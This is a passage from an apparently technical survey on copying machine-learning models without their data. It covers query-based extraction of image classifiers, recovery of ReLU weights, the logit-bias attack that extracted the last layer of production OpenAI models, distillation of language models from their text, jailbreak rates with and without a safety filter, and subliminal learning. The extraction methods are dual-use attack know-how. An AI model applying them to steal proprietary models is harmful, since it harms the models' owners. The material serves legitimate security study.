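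Making images for the easiest dataset took more than nine times as many queries as making them for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the number of queries depends heavily on the teacher's architecture, which a copier may not know in advance. With 200,000 images, the ResNet student's accuracy rose to 91.32 per cent, but making them took 161 million queries. Accepting images at a confidence of 0.6 reduced the number of queries for the original 40,000 images to 15.7 million, and lowered the student's accuracy to 82.45 per cent.

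Mukherjee and colleagues don't compare ZOPGA-KD with generators, but their ResNet test closely resembles Truong and colleagues'. The accuracies are almost equal, but ZOPGA-KD used 44 million queries, while the generator used 20 million. ZOPGA-KD probably needed more because each new search starts from scratch, while a generator keeps what it has learned from earlier images. Mukherjee and colleagues also report accuracy from the pass that did best on the real test set, and a copier could not identify that pass. They have not yet tried CIFAR-100.

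### When the teacher returns only its top answer

All these estimates rely on small changes in the teacher's probabilities. If a nudge raises the probability of "cat" from 0.700 to 0.701, a copier who sees the probabilities learns something about the slope, but one who sees only the label "cat" both times learns nothing, because the label changes only at a boundary between classes. *CaBaGe* (2024), which proposes a more recent extraction method, notes that Truong and colleagues' approach performs worse when it has only hard labels.

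A model that returns only hard labels can still be copied, but this takes more queries than copying from numerical outputs. For small networks and logistic models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues still reached more than 99 per cent agreement, using up to 100 times as many queries. For image networks, a 2021 method called ZSDB3KD pushes noise images away from the teacher's decision boundaries and uses each image's distance from them to construct soft labels. Finding a boundary takes many queries, and Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that copying an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 required at least 4.4 billion. The student reached 59.46 per cent accuracy.

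Later methods do not need the teacher's gradients. IDEAL and DFHL-RS train a generator with gradients from the student, which the copier owns. Vo and colleagues argue that a half-trained student guides the generator poorly and may lead it to produce images that are too similar. Their method, DIP-KD, makes varied images without a generator before any training begins.

The copier mixes random noise at several scales, from a single colour that fills the picture to individual pixels. It then rotates and warps the resulting images, and pastes irregular, smooth-edged pieces of some into others. A preliminary student learns the teacher's labels for these images, and the copier uses this student's internal features to make the images more distinct from one another. The final student trains on the teacher's hard labels and the preliminary student's logits, which partly replace the missing soft labels.

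| Dataset | Images | Teacher | Student, plain noise | Student, DIP-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20,000 | 99.28% | 96.54% | 98.59% |
| USPS (digits) | 50,000 | 95.47% | 42.05% | 94.20% |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 96.16% | 83.35% | 95.94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50,000 | 90.90% | 55.11% | 83.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.21% | 13.99% | 83.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 78.36% | 2.68% | 52.85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500,000 | 66.08% | 0.75% | 28.03% |
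| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 50,000 | 91.29% | 33.21% | 61.84% |
| BreastMNIST (medical) | 50,000 | 79.49% | 61.78% | 77.95% |
| OrganAMNIST (medical) | 50,000 | 87.60% | 24.09% | 82.32% |
| DermaMNIST (medical) | 50,000 | 79.60% | 56.82% | 71.29% |
| BloodMNIST (medical) | 50,000 | 98.19% | 9.09% | 73.98% |

Most of the improvement comes from the noise. Mixing noise at several scales raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 14 to about 73 per cent before any of the other steps were added. This fits Frank and Davis's explanation that a student learns little when the teacher puts nearly all the inputs in a few classes.

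DIP-KD beat the three earlier hard-label methods on every dataset except Tiny-ImageNet, where DFHL-RS reached 30.52 per cent. Vo and colleagues give the number of images but not the number of queries. Labelling 50,000 images once before and once after the adjustment would take only 100,000 queries, though any new distortions during training would add to that. The method works best when the student has the same design as the teacher. On CIFAR-10, an AlexNet student of the ResNet-18 teacher reached 61.30 per cent.

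### Performing as well and matching exactly

A copier who wants a useful model may not need a close match. Jagielski and colleagues used a tenth of the ImageNet images to query a network that Facebook had trained on a billion Instagram photographs, then trained a student on its outputs. The student put the correct class among its top five answers 86.17 per cent of the time, compared with 85.10 per cent for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own labels. The student's top-five agreement with the teacher was 88.16 per cent, but the network trained on labels reached 86.29 per cent without learning from the teacher, so nearly all of the student's agreement came from both models being good at the task.

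Jagielski and colleagues recover the weights directly, instead of training a student, to get a copy that matches on every input. But the outputs don't determine the weights completely. A unit that computes 3 · max(0, 2t − 1) and one that computes 1 · max(0, 6t − 3) give the same result for every t, so a copier can't distinguish them by querying the model. A copier can therefore recover at most a network that computes the same function.

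The function max(0, ·) in this example is called a ReLU, and many networks apply it in every hidden unit. It makes the network's output a set of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink is where a unit switches on or off. In the example, the slope jumps from 0 to 6 at t = 0.5. Jagielski and colleagues move along a line through input space until they find a kink for each unit. At each kink, the change in slope along each input direction gives the relative sizes of that unit's weights. They then use further queries to find the signs and linear algebra to find the last layer.

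For MNIST networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the teacher on all 10,000 test images. Copying the largest took about 600,000 queries. With some training to correct errors in the recovered weights, a copy of a network with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31 per cent agreement after about 4.8 million queries. The teacher misclassified every adversarial example made using the recovered networks.

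The method works only if the teacher has a single hidden layer, with fewer units than inputs, and returns its logits to 64-bit precision. Deeper networks are harder to copy because the copier can't directly control what reaches the later layers, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports even closer copies of some ReLU networks, with outputs that differed from the originals' by no more than 2⁻⁴⁵ over a billion test inputs. Proving that two networks match on every input is practical only for small ones, because the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

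### One layer of a production language model

Commercial language models are far too large for these methods, but researchers have extracted part of their weights through their interfaces. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Its last layer produces these logits by multiplying a list of h internal values by a matrix W. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h, the model's width, is usually a few thousand, so the logits can't vary freely. If a model had three tokens and a width of two, every set of three logits would lie on one plane, and after two independent sets of logits, each new set would be a weighted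 sum of those two.

The copier sends more than h random prompts and counts how many of the answers are linearly independent, allowing for rounding errors. This count is the model's width, h. The same calculation gives W, except that an unknown h-by-h matrix mixes its columns.

OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. By subtracting the bias, they could calculate four logits per query, each relative to the logit of the first choice.

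Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the last layers for about $4 and $12. They also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. Recovering the last layers of these two models would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000, which they did not attempt.

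The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers only a model's last layer, so it does not produce a working copy. In LLaMA 7B, an open model on which they also tested the method, that layer holds about 2 per cent of the weights. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because another version of the attack needs only the bias setting and the model's top token, and uses 3.7 queries per logit.

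Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer, because the operations before the last one are not linear. The ReLU methods don't help, because they depend on moving an input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with tokens, and they can't handle a transformer's attention and normalisation layers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) still concerns ReLU networks, and questions whether the effort of recovering them from hard labels grows as slowly with their size as earlier work suggested.

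### What internal access buys

Kariyappa and colleagues tested how much accuracy their attack, MAZE, lost by estimating the teacher's gradients, by repeating it with the true gradients and changing nothing else. The students' accuracy rose by 3.8 per cent on average with budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, but the difference was negligible with 30 million. On these datasets, true gradients therefore mainly save queries. The saving can be large, since generator steps used more than two thirds of the queries in each round of MAZE.

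Some services explain each answer by showing how strongly each input value affected it. These explanations can reveal the model's gradient directly, even if the service doesn't release the weights. *MEGEX* (2021) uses them to copy the model without having to estimate the gradient.

Gradients alone don't guarantee a good copy, though. In *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access*, Braun, Mundt and Kersting (2024) use the teacher's outputs and input gradients but none of its activations. They take pairs of noise images meant for different classes and adjust them to bring the teacher's logits for the two closer together, so that both images approach the boundary between the classes. Their ResNet-18 student reached 78.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, nine points below Truong and colleagues' student, which had no gradients from the teacher. Yin and colleagues reached 93.26 per cent with a similar pair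 of networks by also using the stored batch-normalisation statistics. Those statistics may therefore help a copier more than the gradients do.

Internal access helps most clearly on tasks with many classes. The table gives strong results for each level of access, all obtained without real images from the teacher's task.

| Dataset | Weights | Probabilities only | Top answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
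| CIFAR-10 | 95.33% (UniDFKD) | 94.02% (shader images) | 83.41% (DIP-KD) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.83% (CAE-DFKD) | 73.27% (shader images) | 52.85% (DIP-KD) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.01% (CMI) | 56.89% (shader images) | 30.52% (DFHL-RS) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pair | 73.8% (DeepInversion) | 55.5% (crops of one photograph) | not run |

The networks and training times differ, so small gaps mean little. Without access to the weights, the copy scores about one point lower on CIFAR-10 and 18 points lower on ImageNet. Without the probabilities as well, it scores another 11 points lower on CIFAR-10 and more than 20 points lower on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some of that second drop may come from the number of queries, because the shader students received new answers for every distorted image.

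Fidelity depends even more on access. Someone with the weights has an exact copy of the model, whatever its size, while Jagielski and colleagues, using only outputs, could exactly match only small networks.

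## Copying a language model from the text it generates

A language model takes text and returns text, so it can generate the whole training set for a copy, including the questions. An image classifier returns only labels, so anyone copying it has to find or make the images. A language model's answers also carry more information than a label, since an answer of a thousand tokens gives the student model a thousand training targets, each in a slightly different context.

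The student has a head start too, because someone copying a language model normally starts with one that has already trained on a large part of the public web. Most image students in the earlier experiments began with random weights. Text alone, the lowest level of access, can therefore be enough to produce a strong student. The head start also makes it hard to tell how much the student learned from the teacher.

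### Having the teacher write the training set

The copier begins by collecting prompts. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, took about 105,000 mathematics questions from public collections and added questions on programming, science and following instructions. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, wanted to copy ChatGPT and found much of what they needed already online, including about 50,000 usable conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. For factual questions, they started with ten examples from a public question set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more by showing it five examples at a time.

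The teacher then answers the prompts, usually by sampling at a chosen temperature. A higher temperature makes it choose less likely wordings more often, so its answers vary more. Yan and colleagues sampled 50,000 mathematics answers at temperature 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0 from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained a student with 4 billion weights on each set. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the student scored 71.9 per cent with the 0.6 set and 76.1 per cent with the 1.0 set, although the 1.0 set was harder to fit. Training on the 0.6 set and then the 1.0 set gave 81.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for training on 100,000 answers sampled at 1.0.

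Next, the copier filters the answers. Yan and colleagues removed incomplete or repetitive ones. Many projects also check the results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes public datasets in which each mathematics or programming problem comes with at least one validated chain of reasoning. Finally, the copier fine-tunes the student on the teacher's remaining answers, raising the probability the student gives to each token in them.

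### When the teacher also writes the prompts

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the copier doesn't need to supply any questions. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. Xu and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the model wrote a plausible user question. They then submitted that question in the normal way and saved the answer.

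This method requires control over the raw input, which anyone running an open-weight model has. A hosted service that adds the markers itself would normally prevent it. Xu and colleagues made three million pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 206 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of 12 cents per thousand pairs. With the 70-billion-weight version, a thousand pairs cost about $1.10.

Meta made the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3-8B on more than 10 million examples that it has not released. Xu and colleagues made their student by fine-tuning the same base model on 300,000 of their own pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT model picks the student's answers over those of a reference model. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

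| Data used to fine-tune Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, an earlier synthetic set | 8.3% | 3.6% | 50.6% |
| Magpie pairs from the 8B model | 22.7% | 14.9% | 52.2% |
| Magpie pairs from the 70B model | 25.1% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Meta's own data | 22.9% | 20.6% | 71.7% |

The student of the 8B model did as well as its teacher on AlpacaEval 2 but almost 20 points worse on arithmetic. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the small share of reasoning questions among those the model wrote. They added 150,000 questions on mathematics, programming and reasoning, which they obtained by telling the model what kind of users to expect, and the score of the 70B model's student rose to 63.1 per cent. The model's own questions are therefore a reasonable sample of everyday requests, but someone who wants to copy a particular skill has to prompt the model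 for questions that involve it.

### Training on text and on next-token probabilities

Suppose a teacher has written part of an answer and gives the next token a 60 per cent chance of being "so", 30 per cent of being "therefore" and 10 per cent of being "hence". A copier who sees these probabilities can train the student on all three. The loss for an answer y to a prompt x adds up the cross-entropy at each position n:

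L_token = −Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y₍<ₙ₎) · ln p_S(v | x, y₍<ₙ₎)

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and y₍<ₙ₎ is the text before position n. This is ordinary distillation with soft labels, applied once per token. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, call it word-level distillation. They also proposed matching the teacher's probabilities for whole answers:

L_seq = −Σ_y p_T(y | x) · ln p_S(y | x)

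Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of just 20 tokens. Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution with one answer ŷ, which reduces the loss to

L_text = −ln p_S(ŷ | x)

This is the usual loss for fine-tuning on text, so fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers is a form of distillation. It doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can have different tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens).

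Kim and Rush worked on translation and chose ŷ by beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences and extends them to find a very likely one. For German to English, the chosen sentence held only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Training on such sentences still improved a small English-to-German student by up to 4.2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The experiment wasn't data-free, because the teacher translated sentences from its own training set.

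More recent projects sample ŷ at random. A classifier that returns hard labels gives the same top answer however often the copier repeats a query, but a language model sampled at temperature 1 might, for example, write "so" in about 60 per cent of its answers, "therefore" in 30 and "hence" in 10. Averaged over many samples, L_text equals L_seq, so the text contains the same information as the soft labels, but the copier needs many samples to recover it.

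With few samples, fine-tuning on individual tokens can move the student's probabilities away from the teacher's. This happens when the teacher writes a token that it gave a low probability but the student already gives a high one, because fine-tuning raises the student's probability further. To reduce this effect, Yan and colleagues favoured answers with many sentences to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did. With 50,000 answers, this raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 76.1 to 79.2 per cent. The method requires the teacher's probability for each token it wrote, which they note that many commercial interfaces provide.

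### On-policy distillation

While a student trains on its teacher's text, it always predicts the next token after something the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. To test for it, Yan and colleagues had a trained student answer the questions it was trained on, and cut off any answer that reached one and a half times the length of the teacher's. The longer the teacher's answer, the more often they had to cut off the student's.

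In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher only scores it. At every position, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and the student moves towards them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a common form of the loss, averaged over all tokens:

L_on = KL(p_S(· | x, y₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₍<ₙ₎)), with y written by the student

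The student now comes first in the divergence, which makes it the reverse KL. Suppose a teacher begins its solutions with algebra 49 per cent of the time, with geometry 49 per cent and with nonsense 2 per cent. One student uses algebra 96 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent. Another uses algebra and geometry 30 per cent each and nonsense 40 per cent. The forward KL mainly penalises neglecting something the teacher does, so it is higher for the algebra student (1.24) than for the other (0.42). The reverse KL is lower for the algebra student (0.58, against 0.90) because it mainly penalises doing what the teacher avoids. A small student that can't learn everything may be better off with one reliable method, which the reverse KL encourages.

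| Training method | Who writes the text | What the copier needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Teacher | Its answers |
| Next-token probabilities | Teacher, or an existing dataset | Probabilities at every position, usually with a shared tokenizer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for text that the student wrote, usually with a shared tokenizer |
| Correction | Student, then teacher | Its continuations or comments |

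Yan and colleagues point out that proprietary models typically don't return probabilities for text they didn't generate, so on-policy distillation mostly suits a copier who has the teacher's weights. A black-box teacher can instead correct, criticise or choose between the student's answers, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026). Yan and colleagues tested correction by cutting off 7,700 of the student's faulty answers at random points and having the teacher finish them. The student's score rose from 74.2 to 74.8 per cent on AIME 2025 and didn't change on AIME 2024, so the benefit is unproven.

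The evidence for full on-policy distillation is stronger. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), a teacher solved 20.5 per cent of GSM8K problems, and a student of the same design solved 14.4 per cent before distillation. After distillation, the student solved more problems than the teacher, and training on the student's own text worked better than training on fixed text.

Plain on-policy distillation gives every token equal weight, although many have little effect on the final answer. *Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns how much weight to give each one. This raised a small student's average score in mathematics by 9.7 points, and the student overtook its larger teacher. This weighting rewards correct answers as well as resemblance to the teacher, so the student is no longer purely a copy.

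How good these students look also depends on how many attempts researchers allow them at each problem. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that some students did better after distillation when allowed a few attempts per problem but worse when allowed many. Suppose distillation raises the success rate on one problem from 50 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 5 per cent to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 27.5 to 45 per cent. With a hundred attempts, the original student would almost certainly solve both problems, but the distilled one could solve only the first.

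### The imitation debate of 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text. Crowdworkers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70 per cent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

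Tests with definite answers gave different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions like those people type into a search engine.

| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model, LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

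Training on the varied conversations made the students worse at factual questions, and adding more conversations didn't improve their programming or general knowledge. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained student 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Raters with little time and no expert knowledge evidently mistook this style for accuracy.

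Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was a "false promise" and that open models needed better pretraining. Their last experiment narrows that conclusion, because just 6,000 questions on the right subject closed more than a third of the 7B student's gap to ChatGPT and more than half of the 13B student's. GPT-4 as a judge showed the same trends as the crowdworkers. This is also a reason for caution about Magpie, whose best scores come from tests with a GPT judge.

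### Reasoning models as teachers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 samples. Each model went through the samples two or three times and received no further training. GPQA Diamond tests doctoral-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Codeforces hosts programming contests.

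| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
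| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | not given |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |

These students had plainly learned more than style, since a confident tone doesn't help with a problem that has one correct number. The reinforcement learning row shows the same 32B base model after more than 10,000 training steps of trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. That model scored nearly 26 points lower on AIME than the student trained on the teacher's solutions.

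A year later, Yan and colleagues got better results with less data. They trained a 4B student on 448,000 samples, and it scored 88.5 per cent on AIME 2024, beating R1, and 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025. The improvement came partly from a newer teacher and partly from starting with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already a capable assistant. Both sets of problems had also been public for months, and some may have been in either model's training data. On GPQA Diamond the student scored 68.4 per cent, three points below R1.

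A student can also outperform every teacher it learns from. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026), several teachers built each solution together, step by step, and a 32B student trained on the results beat each of them on both AIME sets. The student had already been distilled from R1, so it began with much of the skill being tested.

### What decides whether the copy succeeds

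The student's own pretraining matters greatly. In the 2023 experiments, scores rose steadily with a larger base model but not with more of ChatGPT's text. Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining, and that training it on facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. DeepSeek's students fit this explanation. The 7B Qwen student, which started from a base model specialised in mathematics, beat the slightly larger Llama student on both mathematics tests but not on programming.

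Prompts matter because a student improves mainly on the kinds of question it trains on, as the factual questions and Magpie's extra mathematics showed. More training examples also help, though their effect is hard to isolate. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) compared students of 11 teachers and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between a student's score and the number of its teacher's explanations that survived filtering. But that number varied with the teacher, so the differences in score could be due to either the number of explanations or the teacher itself.

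Visible reasoning probably explains much of the difference between 2023 and 2025. A student model can learn almost nothing about how to solve an AIME problem from the answer alone, which is a number from 0 to 999. R1's reasoning on competition problems averages nearly 9,000 tokens, including its checks and changes of plan, and the student can imitate each step. A company may therefore withhold the reasoning to protect its model. But the two studies can't isolate this effect, because DeepSeek also had better base models and far more text. Its 800,000 samples average about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of more than four billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

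Longer explanations aren't always better for the student. In the spacecraft study, the only two students that failed completely were trained by the two teachers with the longest explanations, which averaged over 1,200 characters. These students may have imitated the length and then failed to finish in the required format, although both also had few examples to learn from.

A teacher that reasons can also help by writing better answers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used two teachers, one of which reasons, to train students with under a billion weights to summarise articles and do related tasks. The reasoning teacher's summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student's scored 75.1. The other teacher's summaries scored 68.8, and its student's scored 56.9, no better than the same model without distillation. The reasoning teacher had no such advantage on the other tasks.

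In on-policy distillation, a teacher similar to the student may work better than a stronger one. Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained copies of one student with different teachers and tested them on 172 programming problems. The best teacher, a version of the student already improved by reinforcement learning, raised the average score from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100, while two stronger models lowered it to below 4. The student's reasoning contained many steps that the stronger models would rarely have taken, so their probabilities may have been a poor guide to what should come next. Ma noticed the pattern after the programming tests and then checked it on mathematics, where the student taught by the closer model scored 7 points higher than one taught by a stronger 32B model.

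### Knowledge, style and refusals

A student model easily copies its teacher's style and format, even from a modest amount of text. It copies mathematical methods well when the text shows the teacher's reasoning and the student's base model is strong. It copies knowledge less well. DeepSeek's 32B student trailed its teacher by 3 points on MATH-500 but by 9 on GPQA Diamond. Students can also pick up preferences that appear nowhere in the text, which Tang and colleagues found even with models that had trained on different corpora.

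Students copy some of the original model's safety behaviour along with its style. Gudibande and colleagues gave their students prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and the answers became less toxic as the students trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations. They attribute this to the students learning to decline such prompts the way ChatGPT does. The test measured offensive language, not whether a student refuses dangerous requests or withstands attempts to trick it.

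Refusals can transfer only if the training text contains them. Yan and colleagues' questions cover mathematics, programming, science and instructions, so a student model would have little chance to learn to refuse. In Magpie's data, a safety classifier flagged less than 1 per cent of the pairs as potentially harmful. The student is therefore trained on few bad examples, but probably also on few dangerous requests and few refusals.

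DeepSeek's own service checks conversations with a separate filter, so some of the safety that users see may not come from the model either. On DeepSeek's 1,120 test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 per cent of the time without the filter and 8.5 per cent with it. When the testers added jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training), the rates were 85.9 per cent without the filter and 4.3 per cent with it. A student trained on R1's text doesn't acquire the filter. DeepSeek's safety report covers only R1, so it doesn't show how often the distilled models refuse.

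### Whether the student never saw the data

DeepSeek's student models are the best-known example of copying from text, but they are not data-free in the strict sense. DeepSeek trained them on 800,000 samples that it had also used to fine-tune its own model while developing R1, and some of those samples came from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. An outsider would have had to collect new answers from the finished R1, as Yan and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

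Even then, the student's pretraining data may overlap with the teacher's. Both models have usually been trained on much of the public web, and few companies publish a list of their training data. Magpie is an extreme case, because its main student was the base model from which Meta had made the 8B teacher. That student had seen all of the teacher's pretraining data and, as far as anyone knows, none of the private fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that a copier can do without the fine-tuning data, but not whether the same text would work on a student pretrained on different data.

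The student may also have learned a little from other models' output before the copying began. DeepSeek reports that the web pages it used to pretrain its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it didn't add any deliberately.

One precaution is to use an older model as the student. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for a test of reinforcement learning because it came out in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model, and so could not have been trained on any reasoning model's output. The same precaution would work for distillation, but the teacher and student would still have learned from some of the same documents. To control for this overlap, researchers need models with published training data. Tang and colleagues used such models to compare teacher-student pairs trained on the same corpus with pairs trained on different ones, but they tested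 the transfer of preferences, not of abilities such as mathematics.

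## Behaviour passed on through outputs unrelated to it

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait or skill from outputs that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy of the same model began to favour owls after training on them. They also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where the cause is easier to follow.

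### Learning digits from untrained outputs

In the digit experiment, the network has ten class scores and a few auxiliary outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the class scores, and its training never rewards any particular value for the auxiliary outputs. They still change, because the network computes them from the same hidden layer as the class scores, and training changes that layer.

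The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training data includes no digit images, labels or class scores.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment with 100 hidden units and 20 auxiliary outputs. Their teacher classified 96.4 per cent of the test digits correctly.

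| Student | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer can change | 73.11% |
| Same starting weights, only the auxiliary output layer can change | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |

Guessing gives an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The student evidently learned about digits through its hidden layer, since it did almost as well when only that layer could change and learned nothing when that layer stayed fixed.

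Li and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary outputs from 1 to 100. Accuracy rose steeply at first, levelled off between five and ten outputs, and reached about 83 per cent. The experiment in the table already used more outputs than that range, so differences between runs, or in the noise and the loss, may explain the gap between 75 and 83 per cent better than the extra outputs do. Kitkana and Arora (2026) found large differences between runs in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their 100 students, each trained with three auxiliary outputs, had an average accuracy of 55.28 per cent but ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

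Micaelli and Storkey's student reached 90 per cent on MNIST by matching a teacher's ordinary class outputs on noise. Matching auxiliary outputs therefore produced a worse copy, but the gap was smaller than one would expect from outputs with no meaning.

### Why matching one output changes the others

The teacher and student start as identical networks, so any difference between their outputs after the teacher is trained comes from the change to the teacher's weights. Adjusting the student's weights to remove a difference partly repeats that change, including the part that helps the teacher recognise digits.

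For a single small step, a little algebra makes this precise. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J list how strongly one auxiliary output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·Δ. A gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by η(J·Δ)J, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

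Δ · η(J·Δ)J = η(J·Δ)² ≥ 0

Suppose the network has two weights, and training changed the teacher's by 3 and 1. An auxiliary output that responds to them with strengths 1 and −2 now differs between teacher and student by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves its weights in the direction (1, −2). The first weight moves towards the teacher's and the second moves away, but the overlap with (3, 1) is still positive, at 1. An output with strengths 1 and 2 differs by 5 and moves the student along (5, 10), for an overlap of 25. No output can move the student away from the teacher overall, although an output that doesn't respond to the teacher's change won't move it at all. If the teacher's change was a small step that reduced its errors on digits, a student step that overlaps with it also reduces the student's errors on digits.

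Li and colleagues derived a formula for what happens to the class scores. The teacher takes one step on a digit, the student takes one step on a noise image, and the student's class scores for that digit change by

Δz ≈ η · η_T · W_z K W_hᵀ W_h Kᵀ W_zᵀ e

Here η_T is the teacher's learning rate, and e is the correction that the digit calls for. For a picture of a 7, e is positive for the class "7" and negative for the other classes. The remaining factors are easiest to read from right to left:

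- W_z holds the weights that turn the hidden layer into class scores. Its transpose, W_zᵀ, translates the correction into a change in the hidden layer.
- K is a kernel, a table of how a weight change that alters the hidden layer's response to one image alters its response to another. Kᵀ gives the side effect of the teacher's step on the noise image.
- W_h turns the hidden layer into auxiliary outputs. It converts the side effect into the mismatch that the student sees.
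- W_hᵀ, K and W_z then carry the student's correction back from the auxiliary outputs to the hidden layer, from the noise image to the digit, and from the hidden layer to the class scores.

The return step applies the transpose of the matrix used in the outward step. With M = W_z K W_hᵀ, the two steps together give M Mᵀ e, so the overlap between the change and the desired correction is η · η_T · ‖Mᵀe‖², which can't be negative.

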